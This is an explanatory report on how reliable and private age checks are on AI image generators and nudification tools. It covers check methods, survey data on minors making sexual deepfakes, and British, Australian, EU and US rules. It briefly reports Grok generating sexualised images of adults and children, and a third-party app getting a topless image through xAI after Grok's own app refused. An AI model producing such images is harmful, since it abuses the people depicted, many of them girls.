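# How reliable and private are age checks on AI image generators?

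## What is an age check, and what could it prevent on an image generator?

An age check is any procedure an online service uses to try to find out whether a user is above an age limit, usually 18. Regulators call these procedures age assurance, and they range from ticking a box to scanning a passport. Most of the experience with them comes from pornography sites. The same checks can be used on image generators, which are AI tools that create or edit pictures on request, and on nudification services, which are sites, apps or bots that use AI to make a photographed person appear naked. What a check achieves there depends on how well it tells minors from adults, which harm it is meant to stop, and whether that harm has anything to do with the user's age.

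### Where a check could intervene

In December 2025, five ninth-grade girls at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania heard that a boy in their year had used an AI app to make sexual videos of them. The police never recovered the videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) reports that officers told parents the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis, while one girl had heard that hers showed her naked. The police later charged a juvenile with harassment. The app, Movely, carried an 18+ label, according to the local police chief in O'Halloran's *New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students* (2025). 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* adds that the app came from Apple's App Store and that the boy spent $250 on a subscription.

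Someone could have checked his age in the app store, when he opened an account, when he asked for a sexual picture, or when he paid.

An 18+ label in an app store works as an age check only if the store knows the account holder's age and refuses the download to minors. The labels are also unreliable. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found 31 apps with nudifying functions rated suitable for minors in the Apple and Google stores, at least two of them for all ages. Google says an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store. Stores can act when they want to. In *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found such apps with simple searches in March 2026, but the same searches in June returned none. But a store controls only apps, not websites. In an earlier school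 case, which 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report* reconstructs from a police report, students heard of a tool on TikTok and used it on the web.

On the web, the next opportunity to check age would be account creation, which often comes late or never. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, walked through 20 nudification sites in July 2024. Half required no account until the visitor reached the point of buying or generating, and four required no login even to start generating. Twelve accepted a Google account as login. In principle, an account provider that already knows a user's age could share it with the site, and a provider could also withdraw its login from the site.

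A service can also wait to check age until a user asks for something sexual, which spares everybody else the check. When a tester for the Tech Transparency Project asked one app to remove a woman's top, it only required the tester to click "OK" to confirm being over 18. A service can also refuse such requests from adults and minors alike, which makes knowing the user's age unnecessary as long as the refusals hold. In the same tests, the app for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, blocked every attempt to undress a woman.

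Payment could serve as an age check, because in some countries only adults can hold a credit card, but it comes after the first pictures. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) says that sites usually offer a few free images and then sell credits, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue puts the free allowance at one to five images. Some sites also take cryptocurrency or Telegram Stars, a currency inside the messaging app Telegram. In Radnor, the $250 payment went through, though it left a trace. The boy told friends that he had told his parents about the money, but not about what the app did.

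### The methods

Under the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1, age assurance includes verification, estimation and inference, as the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation explains in *ISO/IEC 27566-1*. The British standards body BSI says in its summary, *BS ISO/IEC 27566-1* (2025), that the standard separates the decision about whether someone meets an age condition from the method used to reach it, and does not always require full identification. A service needs to learn only whether a user is over or under 18, but the methods differ considerably in what else they collect.

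*Self-declaration* means that the user states an age or birth date and nobody verifies it. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the British regulator, lists it among the methods that cannot be "highly effective", the standard that British law sets for pornography. It is still the most common check on nudification sites that have one. Of 163 such sites that British users could access on 1 April 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 61 asked users to click "yes" to declare their age, two verified age and 100 had no check.

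*Facial age estimation* software guesses a person's age from an image of their face without identifying them. It gives a range of likely ages, not a birth date, so it is least reliable for people close to the age limit. Services can add *liveness detection*, which tests whether a live person, rather than a photograph or recording, is in front of the camera. They can also set a *challenge age* above the legal limit, such as 25 where the limit is 18, and anyone the software estimates to be younger than that must take another check.

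*Age inference* is software that guesses a user's age from their activity and account data. It needs a history to work on, so it suits an assistant with long-standing accounts better than a site that somebody visits once, which has no such history. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) uses the term for lookups in bank, telephone and government records, and calls the guess from activity a behavioural signal. Those lookups fit better under the last family, *age verification*, because they rely on a record outside the service. Age verification is proof of age from an identity document, a bank record or a digital credential. It is the most accurate family for people who hold the right record, but many adults don't have one, and a minor may be able to borrow one.

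Rescorla and colleagues conclude that a workable system has to offer several methods, because each one either errs often or shuts people out. In a common arrangement, which they call a waterfall, the service starts with a face scan and requests a document only from people the scan cannot clear. They also distinguish checks that the service runs, usually through an outside company, from checks on the user's own device. In a device check, the phone establishes the user's age once, then either blocks restricted apps or signals to each app whether the user is old enough.

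### Two ways of being wrong

An age check decides whether to accept a user as an adult, so it can wrongly accept a minor or wrongly reject an adult. "Positive" here means that the check accepts the user as an adult.

| | Accepted as an adult | Refused, or sent to a further check |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | False positive | Correct result |
| **Adult** | Correct result | False negative |

Reducing one error increases the other. Raising the challenge age from 20 to 25 catches more 17-year-olds who look old for their age, but also makes more 22-year-olds show their passports. A false negative puts an adult to some trouble and requires them to disclose more data, or excludes them if no other method works. The harm from a false positive depends on the service. It lets one minor see pictures on a pornography site, but on a nudification service it gives a minor the means to harm other people,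 often several. Five girls were harmed in the Radnor case and eleven in Council Rock, another Pennsylvania district, where The Philadelphia Inquirer reports charges against two boys.

Vendors and testers often quote a third figure, the *mean absolute error*, which is the average gap in years between estimated and true age. It is a limited guide to how well a check works, because the same error can let through different numbers of minors. Suppose software estimates that two 17-year-olds are 15 and 19. The mean absolute error is two years, and with a pass mark of 18, one of them gets in. If it had estimated that both were 15, the mean absolute error would still be two years, but neither would get in.

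All of this describes users who take the check honestly. *Circumvention* is getting past a check, either by deceiving it (spoofing), for example with an older friend's face, or by finding a route where no check applies (avoidance). Ofcom counts using a virtual private network, which makes a user seem to be in another country, as circumvention, but calls it user *migration* when people leave a service with age checks for one without.

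### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Age checks on pornography sites are meant only to keep minors from *seeing* sexual images. Under British law, children should "not normally" be able to encounter them. The check therefore has to come before the first such image, but it often did not on the nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues studied. Of the 20 sites, seven asked about age on loading, two at login, five at generation or purchase, and six never. Five of the seven that asked late had already shown nude images, which were partly blurred on three of those sites.

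An age check could also help keep minors from *making* sexual images of other people, and for this purpose a check at the point of generation would be early enough. The risk extends to tools that people wouldn't usually think of as pornography. A face-swap app may show only superheroes when it opens, yet still put a classmate's face on a naked body if a child uploads a picture of one. Such an app could need an age check, or better, a block on nudity, because of what it lets people make.

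The user's age is mostly the wrong thing to test if the aim is to protect the people depicted. Gibson and colleagues treat creating a sexual image of someone without their consent as sexual abuse in itself, whether or not anybody shares it. An adult who does this still passes an age check, and because that result is correct, the case falls in the lower left cell of the table. A nudification site could check every visitor's passport, turn away every minor and still produce nude images of women who never agreed to it, because an age check doesn't involve examining the uploaded photograph or getting consent from the person in it.

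There is also little sign that the people depicted consent. Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in women, and only half mentioned the subject's consent anywhere, even in their terms of service. Users in forum posts collected by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue between December 2025 and March 2026 asked for fakes of girlfriends, former girlfriends and relatives, and one wanted images of a teacher to endanger her job. Lawmakers with this third aim tend to ban the function for users of any age, as Britain and Minnesota did in 2026.

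An age check that keeps minors out also protects some of the people depicted, because when minors make these images, the victims are often their classmates. How many people it protects depends on how much of the abuse comes from minors, and on whether the minors it turns away give up or go elsewhere.

### Four kinds of tool

Where else people might go to generate images depends on how the tools are built. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) separates the AI model, which generates the images, from the interface, the site or app through which people reach it. An age check sits on an interface, and one model can have many interfaces.

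*General assistants with accounts*, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, can do the most to prevent harm, because they know something about their users, can give minors a more restricted version, and can refuse a request from anyone. But in late December 2025 Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children. On 9 January 2026 the social network X limited image generation by its built-in Grok chatbot to paying users, but journalists cited by Ding and colleagues found that others could still use the same function through Grok's website and app. The Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's own app refused to undress women, but a small app from another developer, rated 16+, sent its requests to xAI and returned a topless picture.

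*Dedicated adult image generators* make pornography, often of people who do not exist, from a written description. They are the generators most similar to pornography sites, and an age check serves the same purpose on both. Some also accept photographs of real people, and the third aim then applies too.

*Nudification services* start from a photograph. Many use inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture, and replace the clothes with a generated naked body. Others transfer the victim's face onto an existing nude, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 websites of this kind, which together had about 40 million unique visitors a month. The category has no clear boundary, because ordinary editing apps can do the same thing. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could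 be used to make deepfake nudes* reports that researchers tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could produce nudes of people without their consent.

*Downloadable models*, such as Stable Diffusion, run on the user's own computer. No company handles the request, so an age check is possible only at the download. These models are harder to use, which probably keeps many teenagers away for now. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found that technically skilled users gathered on the message board 4chan, where they shared 156 small add-on files that adapt a model to the likeness of a particular woman, 141 celebrities in all. Less skilled users were more active on Reddit, where links led to 54 commercial nudification apps. Downloads are also hard to control. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000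 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

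## How many minors make sexual images with AI, and with which tools?

In late 2025, 2% of American teenagers in one survey said they had used technology to make a fake nude of another person. In another survey, 8% said they had made AI sexual content, whether of a real person or an invented character. Comparable figures for other countries are scarce because researchers there have mostly asked minors whether anyone has made such images of them.

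### What the surveys found

Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, asked a narrower question: "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn and the research firm Burson surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in September and October 2024. In the whole sample, 2% said yes, as did 1% of the 724 respondents under 18. Thorn asked the question again in November 2025, and 2% of 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said yes, according to its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026).

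The 8% is from *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about media. It asked 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 whether they or anyone they knew had ever created "AI-generated nudes or sexual content". Burson ran both this survey and Thorn's in almost the same weeks and recruited from the same kind of panel, so most of the gap probably comes from the question. Thorn asked about realistic nudes of a real person other than the respondent, while Common Sense Media also counted pictures of oneself, of fictional characters and of people in revealing clothes. Framing also made a large difference within the Common Sense Media survey, where 3% of teenagers who had seen AI sexual content ticked "I made it myself" when asked how they came across it, which is little more than 1% of everyone surveyed.

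It is unclear how many of the 8% had made images of real people. Among teenagers who had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew, and 51% said it showed fictional characters. But these figures include teenagers who only knew someone who had made such content, and the 63% combines pictures of themselves with pictures of people they knew.

A third survey found much higher rates. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025, and 55% said they had made at least one image with a nudification tool. Steel's results section specifies that these were images of themselves. The figure is still hard to believe, because a meta-analysis that Steel cites estimated that only about 15% of young people make ordinary sexual pictures of themselves.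 Among Steel's respondents, 36% also said that somebody had made such an AI image of them without permission, compared with 4% to 6% of the teenagers in Thorn's two surveys.

The way Steel collected the answers may explain part of this. Parents could read the questions before deciding, and only 967 of the 9,098 who saw the consent form let their child take part. Four of the five possible answers, from "once or twice" upwards, counted as having made an image, so a teenager clicking at random would usually have been counted as having made one. Steel removed respondents who answered too quickly or in obvious patterns. But more than a quarter of the children who agreed to take part gave an age outside the 13-to-17 range and had to be excluded, which raises doubts about the panel.

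| Survey of Americans aged 13–17 | Number asked | What counted | Had made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 724 | Realistic nude of someone else | 1% |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 | Nudified image of oneself | 55% |
| Thorn, November 2025 | 657 | Realistic nude of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media, late 2025 | 1,314 | Any AI nude or sexual content | 8% |

Other well-known figures do not measure how many minors make these images. Common Sense Media cites a finding by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, that 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes showing someone connected with their school. Hundreds of students can hear about the same image. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* summarises a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which 13% of teenagers in England had some experience of nude deepfakes, but "experience" does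 not separate makers from victims or onlookers. Ofcom has asked about exposure, and Steel notes that in 2024, 14% of British under-16s had come across a sexualised AI image or video in the previous year.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has the best sampling. Its researchers visited households in 11 countries and interviewed one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver in each, which avoids the weaknesses of panels that people sign up for. But the estimates it has published from those interviews cover children depicted in the images, not children who make them. Asking the same households about making the images would answer much of this section's question.

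### How precise is a figure of 2%?

In Thorn's 2025 survey, 2% of 657 teenagers is about 13 people. Another sample of the same size would have contained a few more or a few fewer by chance alone. The usual 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters:

2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 657) = 2% ± 1.1 percentage points

The interval therefore runs from about 0.9% to 3.1%. This formula is slightly imprecise when so few people say yes, and Wilson's formula, which handles such cases better, gives 1.2% to 3.4%. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so the simple interval corresponds to about 200,000 to 650,000 makers of sexual images with AI. The true uncertainty is larger. Thorn recruited extra teenagers from ethnic minorities and then weighted the answers to match the census, which usually widens the interval, and no formula corrects for how families on a survey panel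 differ from other families.

The apparent doubling from 1% in 2024 to 2% in 2025 could easily be due to chance. Rounding may also exaggerate it, since 1.4% and 1.6% would be reported as 1% and 2%.

Surveys of this size are also poorly suited to judging a new policy, and Thorn's annual figures could miss the effect of one that worked quite well. If age checks or a ban halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, a researcher would need to survey about 2,300 teenagers before the change and another 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the conventional 5% significance level. With 657 teenagers each time, the rate would have to fall to about 0.3% (two teenagers in the sample) or rise to almost 5% for the same chance of detection.

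### Why the true rate is probably higher

Teenagers have good reasons to deny making these images. A fake nude of a minor is illegal under American federal law, and 78% of the teenagers in Thorn's 2024 survey thought it illegal for a minor to make one of another minor. Parents are also involved in the surveys. Thorn recruits minors through their parents, and Common Sense Media's respondents answered on a device that a parent had handed to them. One in five respondents to Steel's survey had a parent present, although their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 1% of teenagers chose "prefer not to say", the same share that admitted to making an image.

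Thorn's question can also miss some minors who make sexual images with AI, because Thorn asks only about nudes. The boy in the Radnor case could truthfully have answered no, since police said his videos showed classmates in thong bikinis. Common Sense Media's definition would have included him. Thorn also did not ask children under 13.

Teenagers are more likely to report that someone else has made a deepfake nude than that they have made one themselves. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 7% of teenagers said they personally knew someone who, while under 18, had made a deepfake nude of another minor. Teenagers may be under-reporting what they make themselves, but the gap doesn't prove this, because many of them could know the same person.

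False "yes" answers can also inflate the estimate, and they distort figures for rare behaviour more than for common behaviour. If one respondent in a hundred ticks "yes" carelessly or as a joke, a sample of 657 gains six or seven false reports, about half of the 13 that Thorn found. Thorn used trick questions, speed checks and bot filters to remove such answers, and these presumably caught most of them. The true rate is probably above 2%, because respondents have strong reasons to hide this behaviour and the checks on false reports are fairly good, but nobody has measured how far above.

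### Who makes the images, and whom they show

Boys appear more likely than girls to make sexual images with AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI sexual content, a gap much too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. Steel also found that boys were more likely to have used nudification tools on their peers, both with and without permission. Thorn's surveys are inconclusive. The rate was higher among boys in 2024 (2% to 1%) and among girls in 2025 (3% to 1%), but the 2025 figures represent perhaps ten girls and three boys.

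In Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, Debby Herbenick, a researcher on adolescent sexual behaviour who advised the organisation, says the gap matches what is known about sexual harassment in schools and sexual assault among adolescents. The 11% includes both images made to humiliate someone and pictures of cartoon characters, and her explanation fits the first kind better.

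Makers' own accounts suggest that the victims are mostly female. Of the 24 people in Thorn's 2024 sample who admitted making deepfake nudes, 74% had made them of women or girls and 25% of men or boys, and some had done both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same imbalance in reports from schools.

In Thorn's 2025 survey, however, 5% of teenage boys but only 2% of girls said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and boys were also slightly ahead in 2024. The numbers are small, and people can report only the images they know about. In the 2024 sample, 27% of the people who made such images had never shown them to anybody. Some fakes of boys may also come from blackmailers rather than classmates, since Thorn lists extortion among the uses of these images. An age check would do little to stop adult blackmailers.

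Of the same 24 makers, 62% had made images of an adult and 36% of a minor. Nearly a third had shared the images with people at their school. The reasons they gave included curiosity, sexual arousal and a dare, and one 14-year-old boy said he wanted revenge for bullying.

### How young makers find their tools

Almost everything known about this comes from those same 24 people, and judging by the rates in each age group, about half of them were already 18 to 20. When asked how they had learned of the tool, 71% named a social media platform, 53% a search engine and 25% a direct link from someone (they could give more than one answer). Seventy per cent had downloaded an app from their device's app store, and 30% had not needed to download anything. With so few respondents, the true figure for app store downloads could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Still, the result suggests that the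 app store is an important place to intervene, and it fits the Radnor case.

Respondents named tools made for generating or swapping images, such as AnimeGenius and DeepFaceLab, as well as ordinary editing programs such as Photoshop and Canva. A few named Snapchat, OnlyFans or Pornhub, and Thorn thinks they meant where they got the source photograph or where the result went. Age checks on dedicated nudification services would miss part of this group.

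The evidence does not show how many minors make sexual images with messaging bots. Thorn's list of answers had no separate entry for these bots, so a teenager who found one on Telegram would have had to choose "another social media platform" or "a direct link". Many teenagers could encounter such bots, because 30% of those in Thorn's 2025 survey had used Telegram.

General assistants reach many more minors than any nudification service. In the same survey, 73% of teenagers had used an AI chatbot or companion. Among users aged 9 to 17, 78% had used ChatGPT, 41% Gemini and 8% Grok. It is unknown how many tried to make sexual images with them. The closest evidence is about viewing. Common Sense Media found that 16% of teenagers who had seen AI sexual content had encountered it on a chatbot platform, and 15% in an app that makes or modifies pictures. Steel's respondents used nudification tools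 more than general image tools, though the doubts about that sample apply here too.

None of these surveys include figures on payment. Minors can pay, as the boy in Radnor did when he spent $250, but they often don't need to because many services offer free images. Few minors seem to expect any obstacle. A 16-year-old boy in one of Common Sense Media's focus groups contrasted AI tools with websites that require proof of identity, and assumed that with AI tools "you don't need to verify anything".

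### What traffic figures add

Nudification websites had about 40 million visitors a month in 2026, according to the best available count, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. That count is a poor measure of how many people make images, because some visitors leave without uploading anything and one person may visit several sites. It also leaves out messaging bots, models that run on a user's own computer, and apps, which most of Thorn's 24 makers had used.

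Traffic data do not show how old visitors are. The 40 million monthly visitors could include 400,000 minors, if minors were 1% of the total, or 8 million, if they were 20%. For the same reason, a fall in traffic after enforcement does not by itself show whether minors or adults left.

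## Which image tools must check age, and what checks do they run?

As of December 2026, Britain and Australia require age checks on image generators that can make pornography. EU rules on protecting minors apply to a generator mainly when it is part of a platform where people publish their pictures, and American state laws on pornography sites are a poor fit for generators. Britain and the EU have also banned nudification tools for users of any age. Most tools that researchers examined in the past year either asked users to declare their age or did not ask at all.

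| Rules | Tools they reach | What they require | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, Part 5 | Services that publish pornography, including AI tools that can generate it | "Highly effective" age check before any pornography | January 2025 |
| UK Online Safety Act, Part 3 | Services where users share content and the rules allow pornography | The same | July 2025 |
| Australian industry codes | Generative AI services, including companion chatbots | Confirmation that the user is 18 before explicit material | 9 March 2026 |
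| Australian app-store code | Apps rated 18+ | Age check before download | 9 September 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Platforms that publish users' content, except small firms | "Appropriate and proportionate" protection of minors | Guidelines issued in 2025 |
| Pornography laws in more than 20 US states | Sites where, typically, at least a third of the content is pornographic | Age check | Varies by state |

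### When British law requires a check

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service that the Online Safety Act covers: those that publish pornography, those where users share content with each other, and those that search more than one website. The Act applies to an image generator only if it fits at least one of these descriptions.

The first description covers most generators of sexual images. Ofcom includes any site or app whose AI tools can generate pornographic material, so the duty can apply even to a service that presents itself as a photo editor. Users must pass the check before they see any pornography, so a service can't check age only when they pay.

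Generators with a public gallery or feed can also fit the second description, because Ofcom treats shared AI images like any other post. Such a service needs a highly effective age check unless it prohibits pornography. Ofcom relied on these duties in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into Novi Ltd over its generative AI service Joi.com. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, Ofcom is investigating whether Novi assessed how likely children were to use the service and whether it failed to keep them from pornography.

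Search services have weaker duties. Ofcom notes that they do not have to use highly effective age assurance, so a chatbot that cannot make pornography does not need such a check merely because it searches the web.

The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to only one user at a time, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's statement during the Grok scandal that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope". Pornographic images are the exception.

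A company can therefore avoid the age check by making its tool refuse sexual requests. This incentive is sensible because a refusal that works also protects people from adults who would make sexual images of them. But refusals sometimes fail, and Ofcom's explainer gives no failure rate at which a tool counts as able to generate pornography. The same model can also behave differently in different apps. The small app that produced a topless picture through xAI seems to need an age check even if Grok's own app, which refused, does not.

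### What "highly effective" means

Ofcom's guidance sets four criteria for age checks. *Technical accuracy* is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests, and *robustness* is how well it does so in real use, including when users try to trick it. *Reliability* means the method gives consistent results and draws on trustworthy evidence. *Fairness* means it avoids bias against particular groups. Ofcom has set no numerical threshold for any of the four, so each service has to judge how many minors it can wrongly accept and still comply.

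Ofcom also lists seven methods that it considers capable of meeting the standard:

- facial age estimation
- matching a photo identity document to the user's face
- open banking, in which the user lets their bank confirm that they are over 18
- credit card checks
- checks with the user's mobile network
- digital identity services, such as an identity wallet
- email-based age estimation, which looks at where else someone has used an email address

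The list is not exhaustive, and using a method from it doesn't guarantee compliance. For example, a face scan that accepts a photograph of an adult uses a listed method but would hardly be robust. Ofcom's July 2026 review found that some services had left out steps its guidance calls for, such as liveness detection or a challenge age.

Age inference is not on Ofcom's list, and Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of the systems that social media companies use. It tells services that rely on inference to replace it or add a listed method, unless they have reliable evidence that their system is highly effective. This may affect general assistants most, because they are best placed to use inference.

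The British government plans to keep under-16s off some social media services from spring 2027 and to restrict their access to high-risk features on a wider range of services. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. These regulations could cover one-to-one chatbots that the Online Safety Act does not. In September 2026 the government announced legislation to make technology companies prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, with protections on devices as well as platforms (DCMS, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). A block built into a phone could work whichever app or website produced the picture, but only if the user had been identified as a child.

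### Australia: a check at login or at generation

In Australia, companies draft codes of practice and the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them. Nine codes now deal with pornography and other material unsuitable for children. The six codes that took effect in March 2026 cover services including generative AI, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) summarises the codes as requiring proof of age to access generative AI systems, including companion chatbots.

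A more specific rule covers companion chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material. Their providers must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving them access to that material. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says that this check may come at login or when the user tries to reach or generate the material. The later check is better for a tool with many innocent uses. The method must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, which is close to Ofcom's four criteria.

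Australia also regulates the app stores and search engines through which users reach these tools. App stores must take steps to stop minors downloading apps rated 18+. Search engines must blur pornographic images until the user logs in and confirms they are an adult, though some of the age checks for this were not required until 27 June 2026, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). Both rules could matter for nudification, because app stores and search engines were common routes to the tools in Thorn's small sample. But the app store check depends on the app's rating, so it would miss nudifying apps rated suitable for minors, such as those the Tech Transparency Project found.

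### The EU: rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) explains how the Commission will judge compliance. Writing "18+" into the terms of service does not exempt a platform. If a pornography platform has no effective measures to keep minors out, the Commission treats it as accessible to them. The guidelines recommend age verification for pornography.

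Many image generators still fall outside these rules. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores content and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Sites where people share AI models or pictures fit that definition, as do social networks with built-in generators. A website that returns a fake nude only to the person who requested it probably does not fit it.

Small firms are also exempt unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A nudification business run by a handful of people could have several million visitors and still be exempt, because only platforms with tens of millions of users in the EU can be designated as very large. The Commission's guidelines recommend age checks, but the law does not oblige platforms to process extra personal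 data to find out whether a user is a minor.

### The United States: counting content that does not exist yet

More than 20 American states had passed age-check laws for pornography by September 2025, three months after the Supreme Court allowed the Texas law to take effect. Most apply when a substantial part of a site's content, typically a third or more, is pornographic. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) argues that such a threshold is meaningless for a chatbot. A chatbot produces each answer on request, so it has no stock of content from which to calculate a share.

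The argument is convincing for general assistants but weaker for dedicated adult generators. Many adult generators could display a gallery of earlier results, which a court could count. A general image tool could produce thousands of sexual images a day, and they could still make up far less than a third of its output. The British test avoids this problem because it is based on what a tool can generate, but it is unclear how the test treats occasional failures.

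The article considers giving minors a separate, restricted product or adjusting the filters within one product to each user's verified age. It expresses caution about both, partly because strict rules could push children towards foreign services or models that run on their own computers.

Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to establish the age of account holders and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, whatever the app contains. Opponents challenged the Texas law in court before it could take effect. Under such a law, the parents of the boy in the Radnor case would have had to approve the download of Movely, whatever its rating. They might have approved it because it looked like a harmless video editor, and he could have used a website instead.

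### Bans on nudification tools

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime in Britain to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating fake intimate images of a person. The ban covers programs and online services, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. It applies if a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for that use, so calling a nudifier an "outfit changer" does little to protect its operator.

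Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from creating intimate images without the consent of the person shown. An age check does not test consent, so on its own it would be poor evidence for this defence. Asking the person in the photograph to confirm their consent would be much more relevant.

The offence is limited in two ways. First, as Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm Kangs, explains, the legal definition covers only images that appear to show an adult. Parliament dealt with tools for making sexual images of children in a separate offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, which was not yet in force in July 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes the target of that offence as AI models optimised to create such material, so it may not cover an ordinary nudifier that a teenager uses on a classmate.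 However, most nudifiers also work on images of adults, so section 99 applies to them. Second, for acts committed abroad, section 99 applies only to British nationals and companies, and many nudification services have foreign or hidden owners.

The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act. It covers AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). National authorities do most of the enforcement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose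 model and those integrated into very large platforms. The AI Office would therefore supervise most of the well-known assistants.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of adequate safeguards, including cleaning training data, training models to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. It does not list age checks, although the "usage restrictions" it mentions could conceivably include one. For tools designed to make intimate images, the preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, which is much more demanding than an age check.

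The EU ban applies only if the image is realistic, the person is identifiable and the picture shows intimate parts or sexual activity. It would not cover a tool that puts a woman in an ordinary swimsuit without her consent. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz, who fears that having to show that a victim is identifiable will make the ban harder to enforce. This should rarely be an obstacle when the picture is of a classmate, because people usually make such pictures to show someone recognisable.

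In the United States, Minnesota banned nudification in 2026. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI systems developed with the intent to create child sexual abuse material or explicit deepfakes of minors, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Because the law requires intent, it probably doesn't cover general image editors, and a service designed for pictures of adults could argue that it isn't covered either. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to Grok in January 2026 under existing laws.

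### What a ban leaves for an age check

If the law bans a tool, such as a nudification site, for everyone, an age check on it is redundant in principle because the site shouldn't admit adults either. A site that ignores a ban carrying a prison sentence is also unlikely to install a good age check voluntarily.

Age checks are still relevant to sexual images that remain lawful. The EU ban doesn't cover pictures of invented people or consenting adults, and Britain's offence also applies to images of real people. Dedicated adult generators can therefore still make images of invented characters, and they need age checks for the same reason pornography sites do. A tool that makes sexual images of real people with their consent needs to check both the user's age and the consent of the person shown.

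General tools are the harder case because a company that wants to offer sexual images to adults needs both an age check for the user and a safeguard that recognises real people. Either can fail on its own. An adult could upload a photograph of a colleague, and the tool could mistake the face for an invented one. A minor could pass a face scan and make cartoon pornography that harms nobody else but is unsuitable for the minor.

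### What the tools do now

General assistants usually set their minimum age at 13. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) examined the policies of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and the search assistant Perplexity. All five excluded children under 13, though Google made an exception for those with an account that a parent supervises. Teenagers who meet the minimum age are ordinary users, so what they can make depends on what the tool refuses and whether the company recognises them as minors.

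OpenAI and Character.ai, a companion chatbot company, have announced systems that estimate which users are under 18 and keep them from unsuitable content. These systems use age inference, the method that Ofcom doubts. The researchers note that neither company had disclosed much about how its system works. None of the five assistants in the study required an account for a basic text conversation, and such a system has little data about a user who is not logged in.

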